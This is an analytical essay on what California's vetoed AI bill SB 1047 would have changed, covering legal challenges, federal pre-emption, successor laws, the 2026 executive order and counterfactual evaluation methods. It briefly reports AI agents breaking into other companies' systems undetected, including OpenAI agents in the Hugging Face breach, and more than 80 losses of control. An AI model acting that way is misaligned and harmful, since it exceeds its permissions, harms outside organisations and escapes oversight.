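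The other likely challenge was under the dormant Commerce Clause, which, as Vanderbilt Law School's *HAL 9000 Among the Several States* explains, stops states from discriminating against interstate commerce or burdening it unduly. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which opposed SB 1047, argues in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that some state AI proposals impose costs on interstate commerce far greater than their benefits within the state. The firm concedes that a recent Supreme Court ruling narrowed the doctrine. SB 1047 treated developers from every state alike. Because OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, California would largely have been regulating work done on its own territory.

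In April 2026 xAI made both constitutional arguments against Colorado's AI law, which required developers to guard against discrimination by their systems. The Justice Department joined the case and argued that the law compelled discrimination, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). That argument would not have worked against SB 1047, which had no provisions on discrimination. The court never ruled on Colorado's original law. Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement on 14 May, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado may have had reasons other than the lawsuit for replacing the law, but the example shows that a strict law can lose its main duties before any judge rules on them.

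### Whether Congress would have overridden it

Under Section 22609, SB 1047 would not have applied "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law". The Constitution gives federal law priority anyway, so the clause changed little. The bill also exempted products made under a federal contract where the bill's requirements strictly conflicted with the contract's terms.

Congress has not passed a law overriding state AI rules. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* reports that by March 2026 supporters of pre-emption had failed twice to attach it to unrelated legislation.

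President Trump also tried to restrain the states without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 told the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and cut off some federal broadband money for states whose laws were "onerous". But neither the order nor the task force can cancel a state law, so the task force has to persuade a court to block it. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) contrasts this approach with airline regulation, where Congress took away the states' power over prices and routes.

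Enacting SB 1047 might have brought on federal pre-emption sooner. Its audits and much larger penalties would have given companies more reason to lobby for a federal override than SB 53 did, and eight of California's members of Congress already opposed the bill. The White House wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI development at all, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026), and SB 1047 regulated development directly. However, 49 more senators would have had to back the moratorium in July 2025 even to tie the vote, although the final count probably exaggerates the opposition, because senators had little reason to support a proposal that was about to lose. SB 1047's audits and largest penalties also would not have started until six months after that vote, so companies would have had few actual costs to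 complain about.

The opposite argument is that an early California law would have become the national standard. Wiener said in February 2026 that SB 53 would make a good national standard, as Broadband Breakfast reported, and some members of Congress seem to have agreed. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill with the same revenue threshold as SB 53 and a similar definition of catastrophic risk. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft added independent audits every six months but also barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. Congress can therefore copy a state's rules and displace them in the same bill. If SB 1047 had been the model, Obernolte and Trahan might have copied its shutdown duty too, or the industry might have fought harder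 for the ban on state regulation and against the duties on companies.

Their narrower FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, would have barred new state obligations on risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, three of the main subjects of SB 1047. The November elections then gave Democrats majorities in both houses, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would let state laws survive if they were more protective than the federal one. If Congress adopts that approach, SB 1047 would have been safer from pre-emption than a weaker law.

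The political commentator Anton Leicht worried more about the effects of the veto than about a backlash against the bill. In *AI Safety Politics after the SB-1047 Veto*, Leicht argued that the fight had polarised the debate and would have done so whether or not Newsom signed. If so, polarisation was an effect of proposing the bill, and an analyst should not count it for or against the veto. Leicht also expected the veto to give an excuse to governments that preferred not to regulate, and to discredit thresholds based on computing power. The prediction about thresholds has held up badly, since SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both use 10^26 operations. Polarisation also did not prevent the unanimous vote in the Illinois House, although OpenAI supported that bill.

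On this evidence, a reasonable estimate is that SB 1047's main duties had a 90 per cent chance of surviving the courts until July 2026. If they did, they had perhaps a 95 per cent chance of avoiding pre-emption by Congress, and then a 75 per cent chance of avoiding serious amendment in California. All three figures are judgements, and together they give a chance of 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.75, or about 64 per cent. The last is the lowest because New York and Colorado both cut back their stricter texts, and Newsom would still have had doubts about the bill.

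### Three vetoes and their successors

Newsom has followed at least three vetoes of AI bills by signing a later bill on the same subject.

| Vetoed bill | Date of veto | Successor and date signed | What was lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, on the largest AI models | 29 September 2024 | SB 53, 29 September 2025 | A year, along with compulsory audits, the shutdown requirement, the ban on unreasonably risky releases and wider incident reporting |
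| SB 7, on automated decisions about workers | October 2025 | SB 947, 30 September 2026 | About a year for the central rule against disciplining or dismissing workers by software alone |
| AB 1064, on children's use of companion chatbots | October 2025 | SB 1119, 10 September 2026 | Eleven months, and a near-ban on chatbots that could foreseeably harm children |

Mondaq (2026) gives the 2026 signing dates. Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?* describes the version of AB 1064 that Attorney General Rob Bonta endorsed. It would have barred companies from offering children any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of such things as encouraging self-harm or having sexual conversations. SB 1119 regulates these products instead of keeping most of them away from children, but it adds independent child-safety audits and still lets families sue. A successor can thus be weaker than the vetoed bill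 in one respect and stronger in another.

The gap of about a year mostly reflects the legislative calendar. California's legislature sends most of its bills to the governor at the end of the summer, so a vetoed bill can rarely return before the next autumn. These three cases are weak evidence of how often vetoed bills come back, because they were chosen for having done so. Newsom vetoed three more AI and privacy bills in 2026, including one on AI in psychotherapy, and they may have no successors.

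### Measuring the delay duty by duty

The delay after the SB 1047 veto is better measured separately for each duty, from the date it would have started to the date an equivalent duty did start. The year between the veto and SB 53 is a poor measure because SB 53 enacted only some of the duties. California statutes normally take effect on the 1 January after the governor signs them, so SB 1047's duties would have started on 1 January 2025 except where the bill set a later date.

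| Duty | Start under SB 1047 | Start in California | Delay by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety protocol | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months, now over |
| Whistleblower protection | January 2025 | January 2026, with narrower coverage | 12 months for employees; 23 and still running for contractors |
| Incident reports | January 2025 | January 2026, for fewer incidents | 12 months for the most serious incidents; 23 and still running for others |
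| Ability to shut down a model | January 2025 | No date | 23 months, still running |
| Yearly outside audit | January 2026 | No date | 11 months, still running |
| Penalties tied to training cost | January 2026 | No date | 11 months, still running |
| Plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster | January 2026 | January 2027 | 12 months, if the state meets its deadline |

The CalCompute deadline comes from the California Government Operations Agency's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*. Under SB 1047, the plan would also have needed money from the state budget.

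If a successor law restores only part of a duty, the analyst can count the missing part as a continuing loss. Suppose SB 53 provides a fifth of the benefit of SB 1047's incident reporting. California would then have lost the whole benefit for 12 months and four fifths of it for the next 11, which is equivalent to losing 12 + 0.8 × 11 = 20.8 months of full reporting. The one-fifth figure is invented, but it affects the result more than the exact dates do. The first year of delay also did less harm than it seems, because SB 1047's penalties for harmful violations would not have applied until 2026.

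The former OpenAI employee's estimate of "about two years" is too high for published protocols, which arrived after one year. It fits audits if Illinois counts as the successor, since its audits start in January 2028. If California passed an ordinary bill in 2027, it could catch up on the same date, which would make the delay two years for audits and three for the shutdown requirement. An urgent bill could take effect sooner. "About two years" is a fair average for the duties SB 53 left out, if SB 1047 would have survived. With the 64 per cent chance of survival estimated above, the expected delay for audits falls from 24 months to about 15.

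### The September order and the November recommendations

On 18 September 2026, California Governor Newsom reopened much of what he had vetoed almost exactly two years earlier. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), he asked state agencies for recommendations on outside audits, a "kill switch" and incident reporting. He also set 2027 deadlines for putting into practice two new audit laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up certification and registration for auditors but do not require developers to hire them.

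The agencies' recommendations followed on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) names the four outside experts who advised on them: the former White House officials Jason Goldman and Alondra Nelson, and the professors Gillian Hadfield and Rob Reich. Several of the proposals revive parts of SB 1047. Developers would have to undergo outside audits, show that they could shut their models down, and report more incidents. CalMatters lists a proposal to extend whistleblower protection to contractors, whom SB 1047 would also have covered, and to former employees.

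Other proposals go further than SB 1047. Developers would have to report a critical incident within 48 hours, compared with 72 hours under SB 1047 and 15 days under SB 53. The state would license auditors and might assign them to developers, as the researchers did with plants in Gujarat. It would also set baseline standards, where SB 1047 would have let each developer write its own protocol. In an emergency, officials could order a shutdown without the attorney general having to ask a court, as SB 1047 would have required. Unlike SB 1047, the proposals could also let the state limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI and make developers disclose how much computing power they devote to automating their research.

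None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but his statement, as CalMatters quoted it, did not mention audits.

### What prompted the change

Without the incidents, Newsom would probably not have issued this order in September 2026. It cites AI agents that hacked other companies, "in some instances undetected for months", and apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI. SB 53 had lacked audits and a shutdown requirement since he signed it, but he asked for neither until the breach and the public alarm that followed.

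The gaps in SB 53 explain more of the order's content. Newsom's emergency office said that the Hugging Face breach fell outside the law's definition of a critical safety incident, and five weeks later he asked for a definition that would cover the incidents developers had recently reported. Legislators had also been working on outside verification before the breach; Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in 2025.

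Wiener said he was glad to see his 2024 framework "still being used to guide policy in 2026", according to CalMatters. That supports crediting the bill rather than the veto. His ideas would have been just as available if Newsom had signed the bill, and California would already have had audits and a shutdown requirement in law. The veto mainly created the gaps that Newsom now wants to close. It may still lead to better audits than SB 1047 offered, but legislators could also have improved SB 1047's audits after seeing how they worked.

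Presidential politics is another explanation. *Newsom’s big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), an Axios report republished by Ya Libnan, notes that Kamala Harris and JB Pritzker, two possible rivals for the Democratic nomination, were also speaking out on AI that week. It adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed both of the new audit laws. Ambition may have made Newsom act faster, but the incidents had made AI safety popular.

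### Existing law and the case against OpenAI

Even without SB 1047, Bonta was able to sue OpenAI over the breach, and did so in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. According to International Business Times UK, he made two legal claims. He alleged that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading the public about safety and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems. He also alleged that its testing was a public nuisance, a harm to the community at large, and that the danger outweighed the social value of such tests. Announcing the suit in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office argued that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from "unsafe experiments". OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem that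 every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices, give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the changes would include monitoring systems and secure test environments. If he wins, existing law could bring about some of the precautions that supporters expected from SB 1047, but only after the breach.

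SB 1047 would have left these claims available, because it expressly preserved other laws and remedies. It would also have strengthened them, since a business practice that breaks another statute can count as "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law. SB 1047's own penalties could have been far larger. Penalties under existing law would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500) if the court counted one violation by each of the two named defendants for each of the 80 incidents. SB 1047's maximum for a first violation was $50 million, on the earlier assumption of a $500 million training run. Bonta would have to prove 10,000 violations against each defendant to reach that sum under existing law. He might do so if the court counted every misleading statement to every customer separately. An order to give up profits could also cost OpenAI more than either penalty.

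In other ways existing law reaches further than SB 1047 would have. Bonta does not have to connect the breach to mass casualties or $500 million of damage, which would have been the weakest point in a case under SB 1047's duty of care. Private groups can also sue under existing law, whereas SB 1047 left enforcement of its safety duties to the attorney general. Four days before Bonta sued, a coalition of advocacy groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, as LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports.

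But existing law did not give Bonta early information. According to the Los Angeles Times, his office said it still did not know the full extent of the problem because OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions. Under SB 1047, he could have demanded OpenAI's unredacted safety protocol at any time, and any audit report once it existed. He could then have compared what OpenAI had promised to do about a warning like the one on 27 June with what its staff did.

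## Compare places with and without a law

The probabilities above for SB 1047 are judgements about one bill and a few companies. Economists usually estimate a law's effect by comparing places that have it with places that do not. This is difficult for a vetoed bill because it never took effect. A comparison can still help if another state enacted a similar rule, or if many places voted on the same measure and some passed it only narrowly.

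Researchers then have to apply the result from the places that adopted the law to the one that did not. States may adopt a law because they have a greater need for it or because their companies object to it less. In either case, the same law could have had a different effect in California.

### Difference-in-differences

The most common design, difference-in-differences, compares how much an outcome changed in a place with the law and in places without it:

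Effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

A₀ and A₁ are the average outcomes before and after the law in the place that adopted it, and B₀ and B₁ are the averages for the same periods in the comparison places. *Statistical methods to estimate the impact of gun policy on gun violence* (Ben-Michael, Doucette and colleagues, 2024) works through the example of Ohio, which in 2004 made it easier to carry a concealed gun. The figures are violent crimes per 100,000 residents.

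| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 431.9 | 326.2 | −105.7 |
| Comparison states | 617.0 | 417.3 | −199.7 |

After the law, violent crime fell by 105.7 per 100,000 residents in Ohio and by 199.7 elsewhere. The law's estimated effect is the difference, or 94 more violent crimes per 100,000 residents than Ohio would otherwise have had. A before-and-after comparison of Ohio alone would credit the law with the fall in crime there.

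This result assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the law Ohio's crime rate would have changed by the same amount as the comparison states' rate. Researchers can't check this assumption for the years after 2004, but they can check the earlier years, when the trends were not parallel. From about 1994, crime had been falling more slowly in Ohio than in the comparison states, so Ben-Michael and colleagues tell readers not to trust the estimate. The estimated effect also drops from 94 to about 34 if we assume instead that Ohio's crime rate would have fallen by the same *percentage* as the other states' rate.

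### Synthetic control and Proposition 99

Parallel trends also failed for Proposition 99, a California ballot initiative that raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack from January 1989 and paid for a large anti-smoking campaign. Californians had been cutting down on cigarettes since the late 1970s, when sales in the rest of the country were still rising. *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies* (Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, 2010) therefore combined several states into a better comparison.

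They began with the 38 states that had neither started a large tobacco programme of their own nor raised cigarette taxes sharply by 2000. They gave each state a weight of zero or more, with the weights adding up to one, and chose the weights so that the mixture resembled California before 1989 in its cigarette sales and in predictors of smoking such as cigarette prices and beer consumption. The estimated effect in year *t* is then:

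Effect = (California's sales in year *t*) − Σ wⱼ × (state *j*'s sales in year *t*)

The best mixture was 33 per cent Utah, 23 per cent Nevada, 20 per cent Montana, 16 per cent Colorado and 7 per cent Connecticut. In 1988, sales were 91.6 packs per person in this "synthetic California", 90.1 in the real one and 114.2 on average across the 38 states. From 1989 to 2000, annual sales in the real California averaged almost 20 packs per person less than in the synthetic one, a difference of about 25 per cent, and by 2000 the gap was 26 packs.

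To see whether chance could explain the gap, Abadie and colleagues repeated the exercise for each of the 38 other states, as if it had passed the law. For each state, they divided the mixture's error after 1988 by its error before. California had the largest ratio of all 39 states, and a state picked at random would have a 1 in 39 chance (0.026) of ranking first.

The method works only if the mixture of states that tracked California for 19 years would have kept tracking it without the law, and if the law did not affect those states. Other researchers have used the same data with different assumptions and reached quite different figures. The first three estimates below come from a November 2020 draft of *Synthetic Difference in Differences* (Arkhangelsky, Athey and colleagues, 2018), and the last two come from an online tutorial, *Six Ways to Evaluate a Policy using R*.

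| Method | What stands in for California without the law | Average change in packs per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | The other 38 states, equally weighted | −27.4 |
| Synthetic control | A weighted mixture of states | −19.8 |
| Synthetic difference-in-differences | A weighted mixture of states and of earlier years | −13.4 |
| Difference-in-differences | Nevada alone | −5.7 |
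| Time-series forecast | California's own past | +4.5 |

Some of these estimates are less reliable than others. The first relies on trends that were visibly not parallel, and the fourth on a single state. The forecast gave a positive estimate because it extended the unusually fast decline of the late 1980s. The remaining estimates show a fall of roughly 13 to 20 packs. *Robust Synthetic Control* (2017), which applies a modified version of the method, also suggests that the original estimate may have been too large. Proposition 99 therefore probably reduced smoking, but even with 31 years of data from 39 states, the highest estimate from the better methods is about one and a half times the lowest. The lowest has a standard error of 7.6 packs, so its 95 per cent confidence interval just includes zero.

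The estimate also covers all of Proposition 99's measures together. The law combined a tax with an advertising campaign and encouraged about 140 local smoking bans, and synthetic control cannot separate their effects. Even a perfect estimate of SB 1047's total effect would not have shown whether the audits or the penalties had produced it.

### Thatcher and British pensions

Synthetic control estimates the size of a change but doesn't show how it came about. Podestà and Madia combined it with the historian's method of tracing decisions to ask whether Britain would have cut state pensions if Margaret Thatcher had lost the 1979 and 1983 elections.

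The number comes from an earlier study by Podestà, which built a synthetic Britain from other wealthy democracies. It left out the United States, where Ronald Reagan was pursuing similar policies. On an index of pension generosity, the real Britain fell from 11.1 in 1979 to 10.2 in 1989, while the synthetic one rose. The method could not separate the effects of the two elections, because by 1983 Britain had already had four years of Thatcher, which left no unaffected baseline for the second election.

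Podestà and Madia traced the steps to the 1986 reform, which let people leave the state earnings-related scheme for a private pension. The Conservatives' 1983 manifesto had been cautious about pensions, and the radical ideas came later from Thatcher's Policy Unit. Neil Kinnock, the Labour leader, announced that a Labour government would reverse any major change to the scheme. Podestà and Madia concluded that Thatcher's victory was necessary for the reform but not sufficient.

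The agreement between the two methods is reassuring because they have different weaknesses. Matching Britain to other countries up to 1979 does not account for a shock in the 1980s that hit only Britain, and a promise made in opposition is weak evidence of what Kinnock would have done in office. Podestà and Madia say the methods can be combined only if the event is limited enough to imagine away without changing much else, many similar cases escaped it, and the outcome is both a quantity and an event. SB 1047 meets the first condition fairly well but fails the second for most questions about harm, so only the historical half of the method is available.

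### Narrow votes

Chance sometimes comes close to deciding whether a place gets a law. If hundreds of towns vote on the same measure, the towns where it won 50.5 per cent should closely resemble those where it won 49.5 per cent. Researchers can compare what happened next:

Effect = (average outcome just above 50 per cent) − (average outcome just below 50 per cent)

This assumes that nothing else changes at 50 per cent and that nobody can control which side of the line a town falls on. The assumption is more plausible for referendums than for legislatures, where leaders count their supporters beforehand and avoid votes they expect to lose.

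Comparing places where a measure narrowly passed with places where it narrowly failed suits failed bills better than the other designs do, because about half of the evidence comes from places that rejected the measure. But this design needs many votes on the same question, and SB 1047 was a single bill that passed both houses easily. The governor then vetoed it, and one person's decision has no vote margin to measure.

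Too few developers have revenue near SB 53's $500 million limit for researchers to use the same approach there, comparing developers just above the limit with those just below it. A threshold based on computing power has the further problem that a developer can plan a training run of 9.9 × 10^25 operations to stay under a limit of 10^26.

### Why frontier AI bills fit badly

Only a handful of companies train frontier models, which limits what any comparison can show. In the test that Abadie and colleagues used, a single affected state needs at least 19 comparison states before the probability of it ranking first by chance is as low as 5 per cent. With five developers, one of them under the law, that probability could not fall below 20 per cent, however large the effect. But a California law would have covered all the leading American developers, leaving none for comparison.

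Comparing states instead of companies does not help when every state gets the same models. If SB 1047 had made OpenAI strengthen its sandbox, every state would have benefited equally, and difference-in-differences would have shown an effect of zero. Researchers can sometimes correct for effects that cross a border. *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects* (2019) does so for California's Proposition 99 by allowing for smokers who bought cigarettes in Arizona, Nevada or Oregon. That correction is possible because most states are too far from California for its smokers to shop in, but people in every state can use ChatGPT.

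Laws also spread when other legislatures copy them. An earlier study of Proposition 99, by Fichtenberg and Glantz, compared California with the rest of the country, including states such as Massachusetts that had since adopted similar programmes. It estimated a fall of about 14 packs a year by 1997. Abadie and colleagues estimated 24, and they attribute part of the difference to the earlier study including those states. New York and Illinois followed SB 53 within a year, so fewer states without a similar law remain for comparison.

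Serious incidents are also too rare for their counts to show much about a law's effect. Suppose that AI agents break into outside companies twice a year on average, independently of each other, and that a law would halve this. Even without the law, about 41 per cent of years would have one break-in or none, so a quiet first year under the law would be weak evidence that it worked. Ben-Michael and colleagues studied gun laws adopted by 36 states, using 37 years of crime figures, and still could not distinguish the estimated effect on the violent crime rate from zero in any year after adoption.

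A reporting law makes counting incidents even harder, because it changes how many the public hears about. If SB 1047 had required OpenAI to report losses of control like the 80 or more it later disclosed to California, the number of recorded incidents could have risen sharply even as fewer occurred.

Finally, companies change before a law takes effect, so researchers usually move the start of the study back to the first date on which anyone might have reacted. For SB 1047, that is no later than the bill's introduction in February 2024, and arguably as early as the White House commitments of 2023. Frontier developers had barely begun to publish safety tests by then, so a study would have little earlier data to match, whereas Abadie and colleagues had 19 years of it.

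### Questions too far from the data

A statistical model can still produce an estimate for SB 1047, but King and Zeng (2006) explain in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* why that estimate may be worthless. A model fitted to data on American presidents can show roughly how much approval falls when inflation rises by 2 percentage points. It will also calculate the effect of a 200-point rise, but the data cannot confirm that the pattern holds for a rise that large.

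They prove that the danger grows with distance. Take two models, g₁ and g₂, that agree at the centre of the data, and let L₁ and L₂ be the steepest slopes that each can have. At a distance *d* from the centre, their predictions can differ by as much as:

(L₁ + L₂) × *d*

The penalties in SB 1047 show the risk of extrapolating from smaller fines. If raising a maximum fine from $500,000 to $1 million had reduced violations by 2 percentage points, researchers could model the effect as 2 points for each extra $500,000 or 2 points for each doubling. Both models would fit the data perfectly. For a $50 million fine, the first predicts a further fall of 196 points, which is impossible, and the second predicts a fall of about 11. Evidence from fines of up to $1 million cannot show whether the second prediction is right. The usual margin of error does not include this uncertainty because it is calculated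 as if the model were correct.

King and Zeng suggest checking whether the imagined case lies within the range of combinations in the data. They asked what would have happened if Poland had become an autocracy in 1990. The data included autocracies much like Poland, so researchers could answer by interpolating between real cases. No autocracy resembled Canada in 1996, so the same question about Canada required extrapolating beyond the data. Political scientists had been asking questions of this kind for decades. When King and Zeng imagined every full democracy as an autocracy and vice versa, 71.6 per cent of the 5,814 cases fell outside the data.

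Existing data offer no close comparison for SB 1047 in force in 2025, because no government had yet combined compulsory audits, a shutdown requirement and penalties tied to training cost for the companies that build the most capable models. In such cases, King and Zeng advise finding better data, finding better theory or asking a different question, because fitting a more complex model to the same data will not help.

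### A comparison that could work

Other AI laws would give researchers better data. California's SB 947, on dismissals by software, covers people with a fixed place of work, so a company with warehouses in several states could follow the rule only in California. Researchers could then compare dismissals at its warehouses inside and outside the state.

Companion chatbots also suit comparison, because their users are numerous and a company can set different limits by age and location. A feasible study would estimate the effect of the default two-hour daily limit for children in California's SB 1119:

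- **Outcome:** the average minutes a day that 13- to 17-year-olds spend on companion chatbots. Emergency visits for self-harm matter more but are much rarer, so they would be a secondary outcome.
- **Data:** monthly averages by state, from a firm that already records phone use with families' consent. The records should start at least two years before the law.
- **Start date:** September 2026, when Newsom signed the bill, in case companies acted before they had to.
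- **Control states:** at least 19 states with no chatbot law of their own during the study. Utah would be a poor choice, since Bommasani and colleagues recorded in 2025 that it already required some chatbots to identify themselves as artificial.
- **Method:** synthetic control, with the weights fixed and published before anyone looks at the results.

The main threat is that companies might apply the limit nationwide to avoid running two versions. Children's use would then fall everywhere, and the comparison between states would wrongly show no effect. Researchers could detect this by checking use among adults, whom the limit does not cover. If children's use fell in every state in the same month while adults' use did not, the companies probably extended the rule, and adults would be a better comparison group than children in other states.

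If other states pass chatbot laws, researchers will have to decide which laws to treat as the same. Ben-Michael and colleagues explain that grouping different laws together gives researchers more data but a vaguer answer, and that there are too few states to answer the clearer question of what each law does separately.

Such a study would also help judge the veto of AB 1064, the stricter bill that came before SB 1119. If AB 1064 would have done at least as much as SB 1119, an estimate of SB 1119's monthly effect would show roughly what California lost by waiting. It would not show the effect of AB 1064's near-ban, because no law in the data is as strict.

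### Historical analogies

When no statistical comparison is possible, people look at historical cases instead. For Newsom's working group, Bommasani and colleagues chose moments when regulation "could have had a counterfactual impact" and drew lessons for AI from them.

Bommasani and colleagues use the histories of tobacco and energy to argue that outside assessment could have led to better policy. In the 1950s, researchers produced strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. The manufacturers' own research confirmed the harm, but they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a warning on each packet that smoking "may be hazardous to your health", and weak federal law displaced stronger efforts by the states. The companies settled with the states' attorneys general in 1998 for at least $200 billion over 25 years. In energy,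 a 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil's scientists later forecast global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy, while the company publicly called such forecasts speculative.

Both cases show that a company can know of a serious danger and hide it, and that outsiders may need decades to uncover it. This supports the audit and whistleblower clauses of SB 1047 more than its other parts. But neither case includes a comparison with a similar industry that had to disclose its research, so nobody can say, for example, how many fewer people would have smoked if tobacco companies had been forced to publish theirs in 1955. The energy case also gives some evidence against the value of disclosure, because academic scientists had reached much the same projections as ExxonMobil. Governments could have acted without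 the company's files, and for a long time they did little. Disclosure might have weakened the industry's campaign of doubt, but the main facts were already available.

The choice of cases also matters. Tobacco and fossil fuels are notorious because the harm was enormous, and a fair test would include industries whose critics wrongly predicted disaster. Bommasani and colleagues add three successes (pesticides, building codes and seat belts) and argue that safety rules left those industries healthy. They did not look for cases in which early regulation held back a useful product, which is what SB 1047's opponents feared.

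They do not claim that AI developers share the tobacco companies' motives, and they note that a state can confine rules on pesticides or buildings to its own territory, which is much harder with AI. The July 2026 breach differs from both histories in another way, because OpenAI first had to work out what its own staff had seen. A duty to disclose what the company knew would therefore have worked less well there than against the tobacco companies' deceit.

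## Use prices and forecasts recorded before the outcome

People choose historical cases after they know how each one ended, but prices and forecasts recorded before a bill's fate was known could not have been influenced by the result. Economists have used such prices to estimate what a failed bill would have cost companies, and the most developed example is the Waxman–Markey climate bill of 2009–10.

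### How to price a bill that failed

The Waxman–Markey bill would have capped American greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit them. The House of Representatives passed it on 26 June 2009, but the Senate dropped its own version on 22 July 2010. *Using a Free Permit Rule to Forecast the Marginal Abatement Cost* (Meng, 2016) quotes two forecasts of the bill's cost, both issued on 22 June 2009. The Heritage Foundation expected the bill to reduce the country's output by an average of $393 billion a year between 2012 and 2035, while the Center for American Progress put the net cost in 2020 at $22 billion. The two groups used different models of the economy.

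Kyle Meng, an economist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, looked instead at what investors expected, starting with how likely they thought a bill was to be enacted. From May 2009 to December 2010, people could bet on the trading site Intrade that a federal cap-and-trade system would become law by the end of 2010. If a contract that pays $1 for a correct prediction trades at 50 cents, its traders are giving the event roughly a 50 per cent chance.

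The next step is to connect these odds to share prices. While a bill is pending, a company's market value V is an average of its value with the law and its value without it, weighted by the probability θ that the bill passes:

V = θ × V(law) + (1 − θ) × V(no law)

When θ rises, V moves towards V(law). Meng therefore regressed share returns on changes in the odds:

Share return = γ × (change in θ) + normal return + error

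The normal return is what the shares would have earned anyway, given how the rest of the market moved. The coefficient γ is the effect of a bill's enactment going from impossible to certain, which is a change in θ of 1.

Suppose a company's shares fall by 0.5 per cent while the odds rise from 40 to 50 per cent, and a general fall in the market explains 0.3 points of that. The other 0.2 per cent is the reaction to a ten-point rise in the odds. Scaled up to certain enactment, the loss is:

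−0.2% ÷ 0.10 = −2%

A company worth $10 billion would lose $200 million. In practice, Meng estimated γ from many pairs of trading days because other news also moves a share price on any single day.

The bill did not have to pass for this to work, because a fall in its odds is as informative as a rise. Senator Lindsey Graham, a Republican, joined the Senate's effort in November 2009 and withdrew in April 2010. Shares of the companies that spent most on lobbying generally did worse than normal after he announced he was joining and better than normal after he announced he was withdrawing.

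In *Forecasting the Cost to Firms of Climate Policy using Prediction Markets* (2014), Meng estimated that enactment would have cut the value of listed companies by about $150 billion, or 1 per cent. Different ways of calculating the normal return gave figures from $120 billion to $190 billion. Unlisted companies have no share price, so Meng inferred their possible losses or gains from their lobbying spending. Including them widened the range to between $70 billion and $240 billion.

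The obvious weakness was the betting market, where only 143 people traded a total of $190,000 over 20 months and a single buyer accounted for 38 per cent of the contracts. The contract also did not mention Waxman–Markey by name. Meng found similar results after excluding days when either of the two largest traders was active, but could not rule out some bias.

A rule in the bill allowed a better check. Waxman–Markey would have given free permits to manufacturers in industries with enough foreign trade and with energy costs above 5 per cent of the value of their shipments. Meng compared companies just above and just below the 5 per cent line, and found that enactment would have raised the value of those above it by 7 to 9 percentage points relative to those below. The jump did not appear at 3, 4, 6 or 7 per cent, and there was little sign of it at 5 per cent in 2007 or 2008, before the bill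 existed. So investors were probably responding to the details of this bill rather than to climate politics in general.

Meng calculated from the size of the jump that a permit to emit one ton of carbon dioxide would have cost between $5 and $19 in 2015. Predictions from the economic models ranged from $8 to $38 and averaged $21, with privately funded models tending to give higher figures. Nobody can check which was right, because the permits never existed.

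Investors may also have expected Congress to amend the law later. If so, the estimates reflect the law they expected rather than the one in the bill. This can help someone judging a veto, because a similar estimate for SB 1047 would already account for the lawsuits and amendments that investors thought likely.

### What lobbying cost

Meng and Ashwin Rode later used the same prices to ask how far lobbying had reduced Waxman–Markey's chances. They estimated that the bill would have had a 55 per cent chance of passing without any lobbying and a 42 per cent chance with it, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Climate Undermined by Lobbying*. As Gabbatiss (2019) explains in *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds*, they then multiplied the difference by an estimate from earlier research of what the bill's failure cost the world:

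(0.55 − 0.42) × $467 billion ≈ $60 billion

Market prices showed only which companies stood to gain or lose from the bill, and by how much. Congressional records showed what each company spent on lobbying, and a game-theory model converted that spending into a change in the bill's odds of passing. The 55 per cent comes from that model, because nobody traded on a version of the bill without lobbyists. According to McMahon, in *The Lobbying Against One Bill Cost All Of Us $60 Billion*, the $467 billion is based on the emissions the bill might have avoided and the Obama White House's figure for the damage each ton does.

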